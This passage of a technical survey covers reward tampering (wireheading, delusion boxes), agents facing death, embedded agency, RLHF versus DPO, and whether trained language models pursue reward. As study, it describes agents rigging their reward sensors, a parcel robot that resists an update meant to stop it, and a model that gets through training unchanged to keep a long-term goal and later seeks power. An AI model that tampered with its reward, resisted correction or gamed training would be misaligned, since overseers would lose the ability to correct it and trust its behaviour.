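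### Evaluating the world instead of the signal

One repair is to keep the agent's evaluation of the future out of its own reach. An ordinary reward maximiser predicts the rewards it will receive, including those it would receive after changing its reward function. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, have the agent predict only actions and observations, and score them with the reward function it has now:

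u = Σₖ γᵏRₜ(a₁o₁…aₖoₖ).

Here Rₜ is the current reward function, which future actions can't change. The parcel robot gains nothing by overwriting its reward, because its current function gives 0 to a picture of an empty office, but it can still play the old picture. The method also requires an agent that can predict a future separately from evaluating it. Learners that only estimate the value of each action seem unable to do this.

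To deal with the old picture, the utility has to depend on what is behind the observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first learn a model q of its environment and then evaluate the model's hidden states. If z is a history of hidden states, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over all z.

This is still a utility function over histories, so the formal class hasn't changed, but the function takes the agent's actions into account. If the robot has just tampered with the camera feed, a picture of the parcel is no longer evidence that the parcel arrived.

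Hibbard illustrates this with an environment of three hidden bits that follow a nearly regular cycle. The agent can observe two of them, and its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it can always work out from the other two. If it replaces its observations for one step, its next guess is right only 99 per cent of the time, because each step has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the cycle. The longer it deludes itself, the further its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent, so it leaves its inputs alone. Hibbard points out that this incentive depends on the noise, because an agent that has learned the model of a deterministic world no longer needs to observe it.

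The proposal assumes that the designer can describe something in the world before the agent has a model of it, and that the description will match the right part of the model. "The variable you can't see" is specific enough when there are only three bits. "John Smith is healthy", another of Hibbard's examples, requires the agent to identify both John Smith and health. The agent's model must also be accurate. Hibbard replies on his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with bad models have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, such as trying to dry their hair with a pistol.

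Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, state precisely which utility functions are safe in this sense. They divide the state of the world into an inner state and a delusion d, which is whatever the agent's sensors do to the true reward. If the utility depends only on the inner state, then the expected utility of an action is

V(a) = Σ P(inner state | a) u(inner state).

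The proof sums the probabilities of all the delusions that can accompany each inner state. The resulting formula doesn't contain d, so the agent gains nothing by changing d. If d can change the utility by at most ε, tampering can raise an action's value by at most ε.

Their counterexample is u(s) = d(u′(s)), where u′ gives the true reward and d is the change the sensors make to it. The sensors are part of the world, so this is a valid utility function over world states. It is highest when the sensors turn every reward into 1, so an agent that maximises it will tamper with them. Replacing a reward signal with a utility function over states therefore helps only if the function ignores the state of the sensors. To guarantee this, the designer has to know which parts of the agent's model represent the sensors, which is hard if the model is a neural network. The theorem also shows only that the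 agent gains nothing by tampering, whereas Hibbard's example gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working.

The same paper considers an agent that doesn't know its utility function and treats rewards as evidence about it. Suppose a chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and 1/3 that it is worth 1. Losing is then worth −1/3 on average. But if the program loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will take this as proof that losing is worth 1. It therefore prefers this plan to a neutral position, which is worth 0 either way. Everitt and Hutter prove that a learner of this kind is equivalent to an agent that maximises reward.

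One way to stop an agent from tampering with its reward sensor is to allow an action only if the rewards the agent expects to observe are as probable as its beliefs about the utility function imply. Losing a game with the sensor fixed to read 1 fails this test, because the agent is certain of observing 1 but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1. This approach assumes that the agent's beliefs about rewards match its beliefs about the utility function whenever its sensors are accurate, and the results cover only a single action followed by a single reward.

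### Histories that end

If an agent can be switched off, we need to decide what a history is worth when it stops. The same question arises for AIXI, because its predictions leave some probability unassigned. AIXI considers every program that might generate its percepts, including some that run forever without producing another percept. It can't exclude these, because no algorithm can pick out all and only the programs that always continue. After a given action, its probabilities for the possible percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, say 0.9. A function that allows this is called a semimeasure.

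Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If no percept arrives, the agent can't act again. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. This 0 appears nowhere in the agent's definition, but it determines how the agent compares dying with living.

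An example from Wyeth and Hutter, whose extension of AIXI to utility functions came up earlier, shows how much depends on it. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 reaches its reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so its value is

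2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Subtracting 1 from every reward means that action 1 gives 0 and action 2 gives 1, so their values become 0 and 1/3 and the ranking reverses.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows us to subtract the same constant from the utility of every outcome, but subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the utilities of histories of different lengths by different amounts. An endless history loses 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, while a history that ends after n rewards loses 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The agent that always chooses action 1 loses 1, and the one that always chooses action 2 loses 1/3 on average. If all histories were endless, both would lose 1, and with a constant discount factor the change would be potential shaping with the same potential in every state.

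The shift doesn't change which action is better if it also applies to the reward after death. If that reward falls from 0 to −1 along with the others, always choosing action 2 is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and action 1 is still better. A designer who wants to shift the rewards therefore has to specify the reward after death.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action certain to kill it immediately if all rewards are at least 0 and it can still earn a positive reward. They also prove that, if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent destroys itself once it is capable enough, but acknowledge that an agent seeking its own destruction would also be dangerous.

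AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it has trouble learning about its own death because it only ever observes that it has survived. Suppose it compares two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that under one of them it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. If it considers both equally probable at first, then after it survives 50 steps it considers the safe hypothesis about 194 times as probable as the risky one, even if the risky one is true. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the history AIXI actually experiences, its estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to 0. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because if it has never jumped and walking is safe, its survival isn't evidence about the danger of cliffs.

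### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's chance of death. Probability goes missing because some programs stop making predictions, which may reflect the programs more than the world. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing it over the possible continuations of the history, and values each policy by its lowest expected utility across these distributions. This value is called a Choquet integral.

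If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. But in the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so an ignorant agent assumes that any reward it can't predict will be 1. The weights of all the rewards add up to 1, and the agent that always chooses action 2 can predict rewards for only 1/3 of that weight on average. Assuming a reward of 1 for the other 2/3 raises its value from 2/3 to 4/3.

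| Reading and change | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, original rewards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, 1 subtracted from each reward | 0 | 1/3 |
| Death, 1 subtracted from the utility of each complete outcome | 0 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, original rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, 1 subtracted from each reward | 0 | 1/3 |

Reading the gap as ignorance removes the flip, because every history the agent considers is endless and loses exactly 1. But that doesn't make the reading correct. If action 2 really destroys the agent half the time, an agent that expects at least 1 per step afterwards is mistaken. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

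The death reading is more flexible, because a designer can give a history that ends any utility at all. Under the ignorance reading, the history's utility must equal that of its worst continuation. However, the ignorance reading makes values easier to compute in one respect. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, although we may never know how close the latest estimate is. AIXI's probabilities are lower semicomputable, since their estimates grow as more programs produce output. If all rewards are positive, each increase in probability also raises the estimated value. With negative rewards, an increase can lower the estimated value, so an earlier estimate may be too high.

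Wyeth and Hutter prove that under the ignorance reading, the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable. Under the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. The practical gain is small, because the known methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property.

### What the fixed boundary leaves out

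A delusion box gives the agent control over its inputs, and death removes it from the world, but both models still place the agent's reasoning outside the world. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. *Embedded Agents* (2018), a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic". These agents interact with their environment only through set channels, and they must be larger than the environment to model it. They don't usually reason about themselves, because they are made of different stuff from the things they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant find the same assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

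As a result, "the value of a policy" becomes ambiguous. In Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, the environment can change the agent's policy from one step to the next. A policy's value could then mean how well things would go if the agent followed it forever, or how well they would go if the agent adopted it now and something might replace it later. Suppose engineers plan to reprogram the parcel robot tonight so that it stops delivering parcels. Its future deliveries would be worth 10, and blocking the update would subtract 1.

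| Calculation | Allow the update | Block the update |
|---|---|---|
| The robot follows its policy for ever | 10 | 9 |
| The update may replace the policy | 0 | 9 |

A robot that uses the first calculation is indifferent to the update, but for the same reason it sees no benefit in improving itself. A robot that uses the second resists the update. The two calculations always agree in an MDP or in AIXI's usual model, because nothing in those models can change the agent's policy.

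The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine this "joint AIXI" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its actions well, even if they are worse at predicting percepts. In a simple environment where each percept copies the last action, ordinary AIXI learns the rule, but for some action sequences the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts tends to 0. These sequences are incomputable and chosen to cause this failure, and no one knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

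AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI. Researchers at MIRI addressed this problem by adding a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. With it, the agent and its possible environments are equally hard to compute, and the agent can include itself in its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on this approach with a new class of models that predict actions and percepts together, so that an embedded agent's beliefs can include the truth about its own behaviour.

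Other work also makes the agent's computation part of the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define a measure of intelligence for agents when the environment computes them, can modify them, and limits the time and space they can use. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) likewise treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent step by step, and measures the agent's capabilities relative to that computer.

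## Reward models and direct policy training in language models

Developers of language models use the translation between rewards and policies in training. A language model is a policy. Given a prompt and what it has written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability π(y|x) of the whole response to a prompt x. To improve the responses, developers ask people which of two responses is better.

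Two main methods use these comparisons to train a new policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, which scores each response, and then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference policy, usually its own earlier version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from RLHF by showing that the two have the same optimum. In their experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. Most later studies comparing the two have favoured RLHF, so at least one condition of the derivation must fail in practice.

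### From a reward to a policy and back

Both routes usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If response y₁ has reward r(x, y₁) and y₂ has reward r(x, y₂), people prefer y₁ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With a reward gap of 1, people choose the better response 73 per cent of the time. The first stage of RLHF finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The second stage finds the policy that maximises

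E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the policy equals the reference and positive otherwise. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference, so 1/β here corresponds to the β of Boltzmann-rational agents.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

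π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when π = π*. This is the Boltzmann rule that Pitis derived from axioms, weighted by the reference policy.

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

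The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. We can therefore write the Bradley–Terry probability without mentioning rewards. If y_w is the response that people chose and y_l the one they rejected, DPO minimises the average of

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that DPO still learns a reward model. The rewards are implicit in the policy, as β log(π/π_ref).

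For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives the better one a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, the reward gap is 1, and β = 1. RLHF multiplies the better answer's odds of 1 to 9 by e, which raises its probability to about 0.23. In the DPO training data, people choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time. DPO fits this rate exactly if the implicit reward gap is 1, so it also multiplies the odds by e and raises the probability to about 0.23.

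Rafailov and colleagues prove that the translation loses only a constant for each prompt, which affects neither preferences nor the best policy. The equality of the two optima depends on four conditions:

- **Bradley–Terry preferences.** If people's combined choices form a cycle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A, no reward function fits them.
- **Coverage.** The comparisons must include enough of the possible responses. If people only compare A with B, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy that nearly always produces an unseen response C can fit perfectly. RLHF's penalty does count C. If all scores lie within a range R, RLHF can change no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β).
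- **Rich enough model classes.** The reward model must be able to represent the true rewards, and the language model must be able to represent the best policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states this condition, called realizability, separately from the other two above.
- **Exact optimisation.** Training must reach the optimum at each stage.

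### When the two model classes match

The third condition is stronger than necessary if the two models have matching limitations. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider a reward model that can represent the rewards implicit in the available policies and no others. Fitting the comparisons then selects the same reward function in RLHF as in direct policy training. The second stage of RLHF looks for the available policy closest to the one this reward implies, and because the implied policy is itself available, it finds that policy. The theorem assumes exact optimisation but holds for any amount of data and any coverage. If there is a reference policy, the theorem also requires that the best-fitting of all possible policies be available.

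The theorem makes the success of two-stage training puzzling. Fitting a reward model can only lose information about people's preferences, and labelling new samples with that model can't add any. Swamy and colleagues tested whether two-stage training had a real advantage over direct training by making the two routes as similar as they could. They trained models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. For the direct route, they ran DPO on human comparisons. For the two-stage route, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons from the same starting model, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both routes used the same optimiser and settings.

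GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher for every fraction of the comparisons the researchers used. They then looked for evidence against five explanations for the difference.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples carry extra information | The reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons |
| DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy | Both routes used the same penalty, and adding a KL term to DPO doesn't fully close the gap |
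| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Two-stage training still improved a DPO policy when all comparisons came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

Swamy and colleagues conclude that some of these factors may contribute, but that together they are not a complete explanation. The evidence about varied data is mixed. When the comparisons came from one model, two-stage training matched DPO if both started from the original model, and improved on it only if two-stage training started from the DPO policy.

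### Checking and generating

Their own explanation is that checking a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model has to recognise a good summary once it is complete. A policy has to know at every token which continuations are likely to turn out well. In the best policy, the logarithm of a token's probability, relative to the reference, depends on

q = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference policy might complete the response after that token. The value q can be complicated even when r is simple. DPO has to learn q from the comparisons. RLHF can learn r from them and leave the calculation of q to the second stage, so it considers only policies that are optimal for fairly simple rewards. The translation from policy to reward takes one logarithm, but the translation from reward to policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

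This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when generating is as easy as checking. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where two-stage training improved the DPO policy by only about 1 point. They then replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To score a summary this way, a model must in effect be able to reproduce the human-written one, so generating a good summary is no harder than checking one. Two-stage training gave no improvement, although more DPO training still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

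These are good tests because the other explanations don't obviously predict either result. But the main experiment only approximates the theorem's matching classes. The reward model gives one score to a complete summary, while a policy's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Networks of the same size may not represent the same functions in these two forms.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that a policy can learn to check answers without learning to generate them. They trained models to find Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model, but the policy used to compute the implicit reward never produced a correct route.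 They also prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ even if the policy's chance of a correct response rises by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If the reference policy succeeds once in a billion attempts and δ = β, the new policy may succeed fewer than three times in a billion.

The result refutes the claim that DPO must always learn to generate good responses in order to rank them, but it does less to weaken the explanation of the summarisation results. If the reference policy almost never finds a correct route, q is nearly the same for all early tokens and differs only towards the end, when it becomes clear whether the route is correct. Learning q is then little harder than learning to check a route. If the reference policy often writes decent summaries, however, its early choices matter, and q is a more complicated function than the reward.

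Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards are weak because they depend on particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In their experiments with six language models, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Dependence on tokens could explain some of the difference in accuracy that Swamy and colleagues found, and is compatible with their own explanation.

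### Limited models and limited data

Training a reward model first and training the policy directly can have different optima, even with unlimited data, if their model classes don't match. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the implicit reward that best predicts the comparisons, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears. If the true reward is not among the available implicit rewards, the result depends on which pairs people compared.

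Their example has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each response the same probability. The policy being trained has one adjustable number, θ, and the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. People usually choose the middle one, so DPO raises θ, which also makes the best response less likely. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

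| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

The best response therefore has a probability of 0.66 under RLHF and only 0.09 under DPO, which does worse than no training. More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help. RLHF succeeds here because it has the true reward. The theorem on matching classes implies that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if its reward model could represent only the rewards implicit in these policies. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, that adds adjustable terms to the implicit rewards to fit the comparisons better. It predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than DPO.

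Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out whether training a reward model first or training the policy directly produces the better policy with unlimited data. They score each policy on RLHF's objective, using the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class includes the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
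| **Policy class doesn't include it** | RLHF at least as good | Either may win; equal if the classes match |

The paper's experiments with a 774-million-parameter model fit this pattern. RLHF did better when it used the true reward and half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when most of the reward model was frozen instead. If the reward and policy classes match but are too limited, collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses can work better than either method. In the summarisation experiment, by contrast, a reward model labelled the new samples.

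Limited data might explain an advantage for RLHF even when the model classes match. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to k log d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The policy must learn q for the first token, which combines its reward with the value of what may follow and can depend on all d features. Its error is at least proportional to d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the two rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constant factors.

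This supports the idea that a reward can be easier to learn than its best policy even if both have the same number of parameters. However, the fast rate requires searching over small sets of features, which is generally impractical for large d. Shi and colleagues also analyse an efficient method whose error is at most of order √(k log d/n). They prove the lower bound for DPO only when n is at least about d², and for such n the efficient method's guarantee is no better than DPO's lower bound.

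### A reference policy that favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs another condition. The best RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in every comparison. By the formula for π*, this means that

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

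They state that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this holds.

RLHF and DPO can share an optimum even when the condition fails. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the left side is log(1/9), or about −2.2, and the right side is −1, yet both methods give the better answer a probability of 0.23. The condition determines only whether their shared optimum favours the better answer. Here it doesn't, because the reference policy makes the worse answer nine times as likely as the better one, and a reward gap of 1 with β = 1 multiplies the better answer's odds only by e. A developer who wants the better answer to be more likely could set β below about 0.46, or start from a better reference policy.

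Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whichever answer the best policy favours. The claimed difference between the methods comes from a change of assumptions within their proof. They assume comparisons in the Bradley–Terry proportions, so that the better answer sometimes loses, when showing that the methods agree if the condition holds. But when they argue that the methods disagree if it fails, they use a loss in which the better answer always wins. Under that assumption, raising the better answer's probability always reduces DPO's loss, whether or not the condition holds.

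| Training | Reference 0.1 (condition fails) | Reference 0.5 (condition holds) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| DPO, better answer wins 73 per cent of comparisons | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| DPO, better answer wins every comparison | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| RLHF with a reward fitted to those one-sided comparisons | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |

One-sided comparisons are common in practice because many datasets contain only one judgement of each pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that the best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, so the policy overfits regardless of β. Both routes have this problem. In practice, the gaps stay finite because training stops early and a network can't fit each pair independently. But the two routes may stop at different gaps, so their policies can differ even though their ideal optima agree.

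Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses this problem by replacing the reward in RLHF's objective with the probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes it as a response to overfitting in both DPO and RLHF. With one-sided comparisons, IPO trains the policy to raise the log-odds of the preferred answer by 1/(2β). In the example, this would raise the better answer's probability from 0.1 to about 0.15 and no further.

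Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO may learn slowly in practice, because its updates for a pair shrink as the policy improves on the reference. In the example with one-sided comparisons, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 when the two answers are equally likely. Training could therefore end while the policy still favours the worse answer. They call such policies undesirable, but RLHF's own optimum is one of them, since it gives the better answer a probability of only 0.23.

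They report that 45.5 per cent of the pairs in one dataset violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response usually has a lower probability than a short one, and a pair can violate the condition just because people preferred the longer response. The average reward gap was also only about 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose the better response barely more than half the time, so the scores may not be on the scale the formula requires.

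Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds to RLHF's objective a bonus for making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. With the bonus weight they use in their experiments, CPO's loss would give the better answer in the example a probability of about 0.83. CPO scored 32.6 per cent on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 28.9 for DPO. The difference was larger when they spoiled the reference policy by training it on rejected responses from a fifth of the data. CPO's length-corrected win rate on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, was then 27.6 per cent, compared with 17.2 for DPO. These results are evidence that a policy should move further from a bad reference than it would under RLHF's objective. They don't show that DPO and RLHF have different optima, since CPO improves on DPO by changing the objective that DPO and RLHF share.

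## The reward used in training and the goal of the trained system

RLHF and DPO both use people's judgements to select a policy. Developers also train language models with rewards for passing software tests or giving correct answers. Training with rewards selects a policy for the reward it earns, but this doesn't establish whether the policy aims at reward, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward.

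Textbooks treat the reward used in training and the goal of the trained system as the same thing when they state that a reinforcement learning agent maximises its expected return. This causes no problems for an optimal policy in a known MDP, because we can predict what the policy does in any state by working out which action gives the highest expected return, whatever goes on inside the agent. For a trained system, the same method works reliably only if training reached the optimum and the situations we ask about resemble those in training.

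### Two policies with the same training reward

Suppose a scanner on the office shelf gives the parcel robot a reward of 1 when the robot puts a parcel under it. One policy takes parcels to the office shelf, and another takes them to the scanner, wherever it is. In training the scanner is always on the office shelf, so both policies take the same actions and earn the same reward. If someone then moves the scanner to the loading bay, the first policy still takes parcels to the office shelf, while the second takes them to the loading bay.

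| Policy | Scanner in the office | Scanner in the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the office | Delivery, reward 1 | Delivery, reward 0 |
| Go to the scanner | Delivery, reward 1 | No delivery, reward 1 |

If we treat reward as the robot's utility, we predict the scanner policy correctly whether or not the scanner is in the office, but we predict the office policy correctly only when it is. The training rewards fit both policies, so we can't use them to determine which one the robot has learned. Similarly, behaviour in one environment fits many reward functions.

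The office policy and the scanner policy earn the same reward only if the scanner is always in the office during training. Suppose the scanner is in the loading bay in 5 per cent of training episodes, so the office policy earns 95 per cent as much as the scanner policy, and each round of training multiplies the odds between the policies by the ratio of their average rewards. A robot that starts by following the scanner policy in 1 per cent of episodes will then follow it in half of them after about 90 rounds. If the scanner is always in the office, the share stays at 1 per cent.

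### How reward changes a policy

In *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, Vladimir Mikulik distinguishes between being optimised for something and optimising for it. A bottle cap can be highly optimised for its purpose without pursuing anything. Evolution selected people for replication, but most people don't care about replication in itself; if they did, many more would donate sperm and eggs.

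Mikulik's main example is an agent that learns to reach the exits of mazes where the exit door is always red. In new mazes, the doors are blue and other objects are red. The agent might still find the exits, or it might walk into walls. It might also find the red objects, skilfully and every time. It would then seem to have a goal, but anyone using the training reward to predict its destination would be wrong.

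Mikulik argues that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward only between actions, to change the policy. At best, the policy contains an accurate representation of the reward function.

This argument shows that a trained policy need not pursue reward, but a policy still could. People try to secure a good reputation that will outlast them, though they will never observe it. Similarly, a language model that has read about how developers train language models can act on its expectations about a grader. Its objective would then be its own representation of the reward, which may be mistaken.

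Alex Turner makes a stronger argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that mainly value their reward signal, and denies that reward is a kind of utility function. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, rather than expressing how good an outcome is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* borrows Turner's example of a circuit that makes an agent grab any trash near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, although nothing in the circuit refers to reward.

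The mathematics of the simplest policy-gradient methods fits this description. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains, these methods reinforce each action in proportion to its return. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the size of the training step, the update for the action at time t is

Δθ = α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

The gradient ∇ log π is the direction that makes the action taken more likely, and the return Gₜ only sets how far to move in that direction. An action that the policy never takes adds no term to the update. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of pressing a button that gives a reward of 100. After 10,000 episodes, there is a 99 per cent chance that it has never pressed the button, so training has probably never reinforced pressing it. An agent that knew about the button and had reward as its utility would press it at once, just as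 Ring and Orseau's idealised agents would use their delusion box. *The behavioral selection model* gives a similar reason why many current language models probably finish training without learning some of the cheats that would raise their reward.

But the same mechanism gives an argument against Turner's prediction. Working out what the grader will reward is itself a computation that can lead to rewarded actions. If a model sometimes does this and it helps, training will strengthen it like any other useful computation.

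### Traits that spread without earning reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how any measurable trait of a model's responses changes during training. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

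ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where the covariance is over responses from the model before the update. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. A trait spreads if responses that have it become more likely, whether or not the trait made them successful.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the model mentions the grader in 30 per cent of its correct answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones, or 20 per cent overall. An update then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8, which raises the share of correct answers to 60 per cent. The covariance between this factor and mentioning the grader is 0.02, so mentions rise to 22 per cent, although no reward depended on them.

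Soubki and colleagues tested the formula by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. The share of suggestions that were correct varied between runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. In later tests with only wrong suggestions, the models trained on suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every one.

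The formula tracked the growth of this habit closely, but it is an identity that holds for any change in a policy, and calculating ω requires the updated policy. The close fit therefore confirms that the researchers can estimate the covariance from samples, but it doesn't explain why a particular trait spreads.

The habit of following suggestions is more informative. A model that could do the sums and aimed at correct answers would ignore a wrong suggestion. A model that couldn't do them would do best to follow a source that had been right 90 per cent of the time, even if it aimed only at reward. To treat reward as a model's utility, we therefore also need to know what the model can work out and what it believes.

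### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motives that can lead a system to earn the highest possible reward in training. The system might pursue reward, or something closely tied to it. It might have a long-term goal that it can achieve only if it gets through training unchanged, in which case it would probably seek power later. Or it might have several narrow motives, such as passing tests and getting high scores from a reward model, that together produce the actions that earn the most reward.

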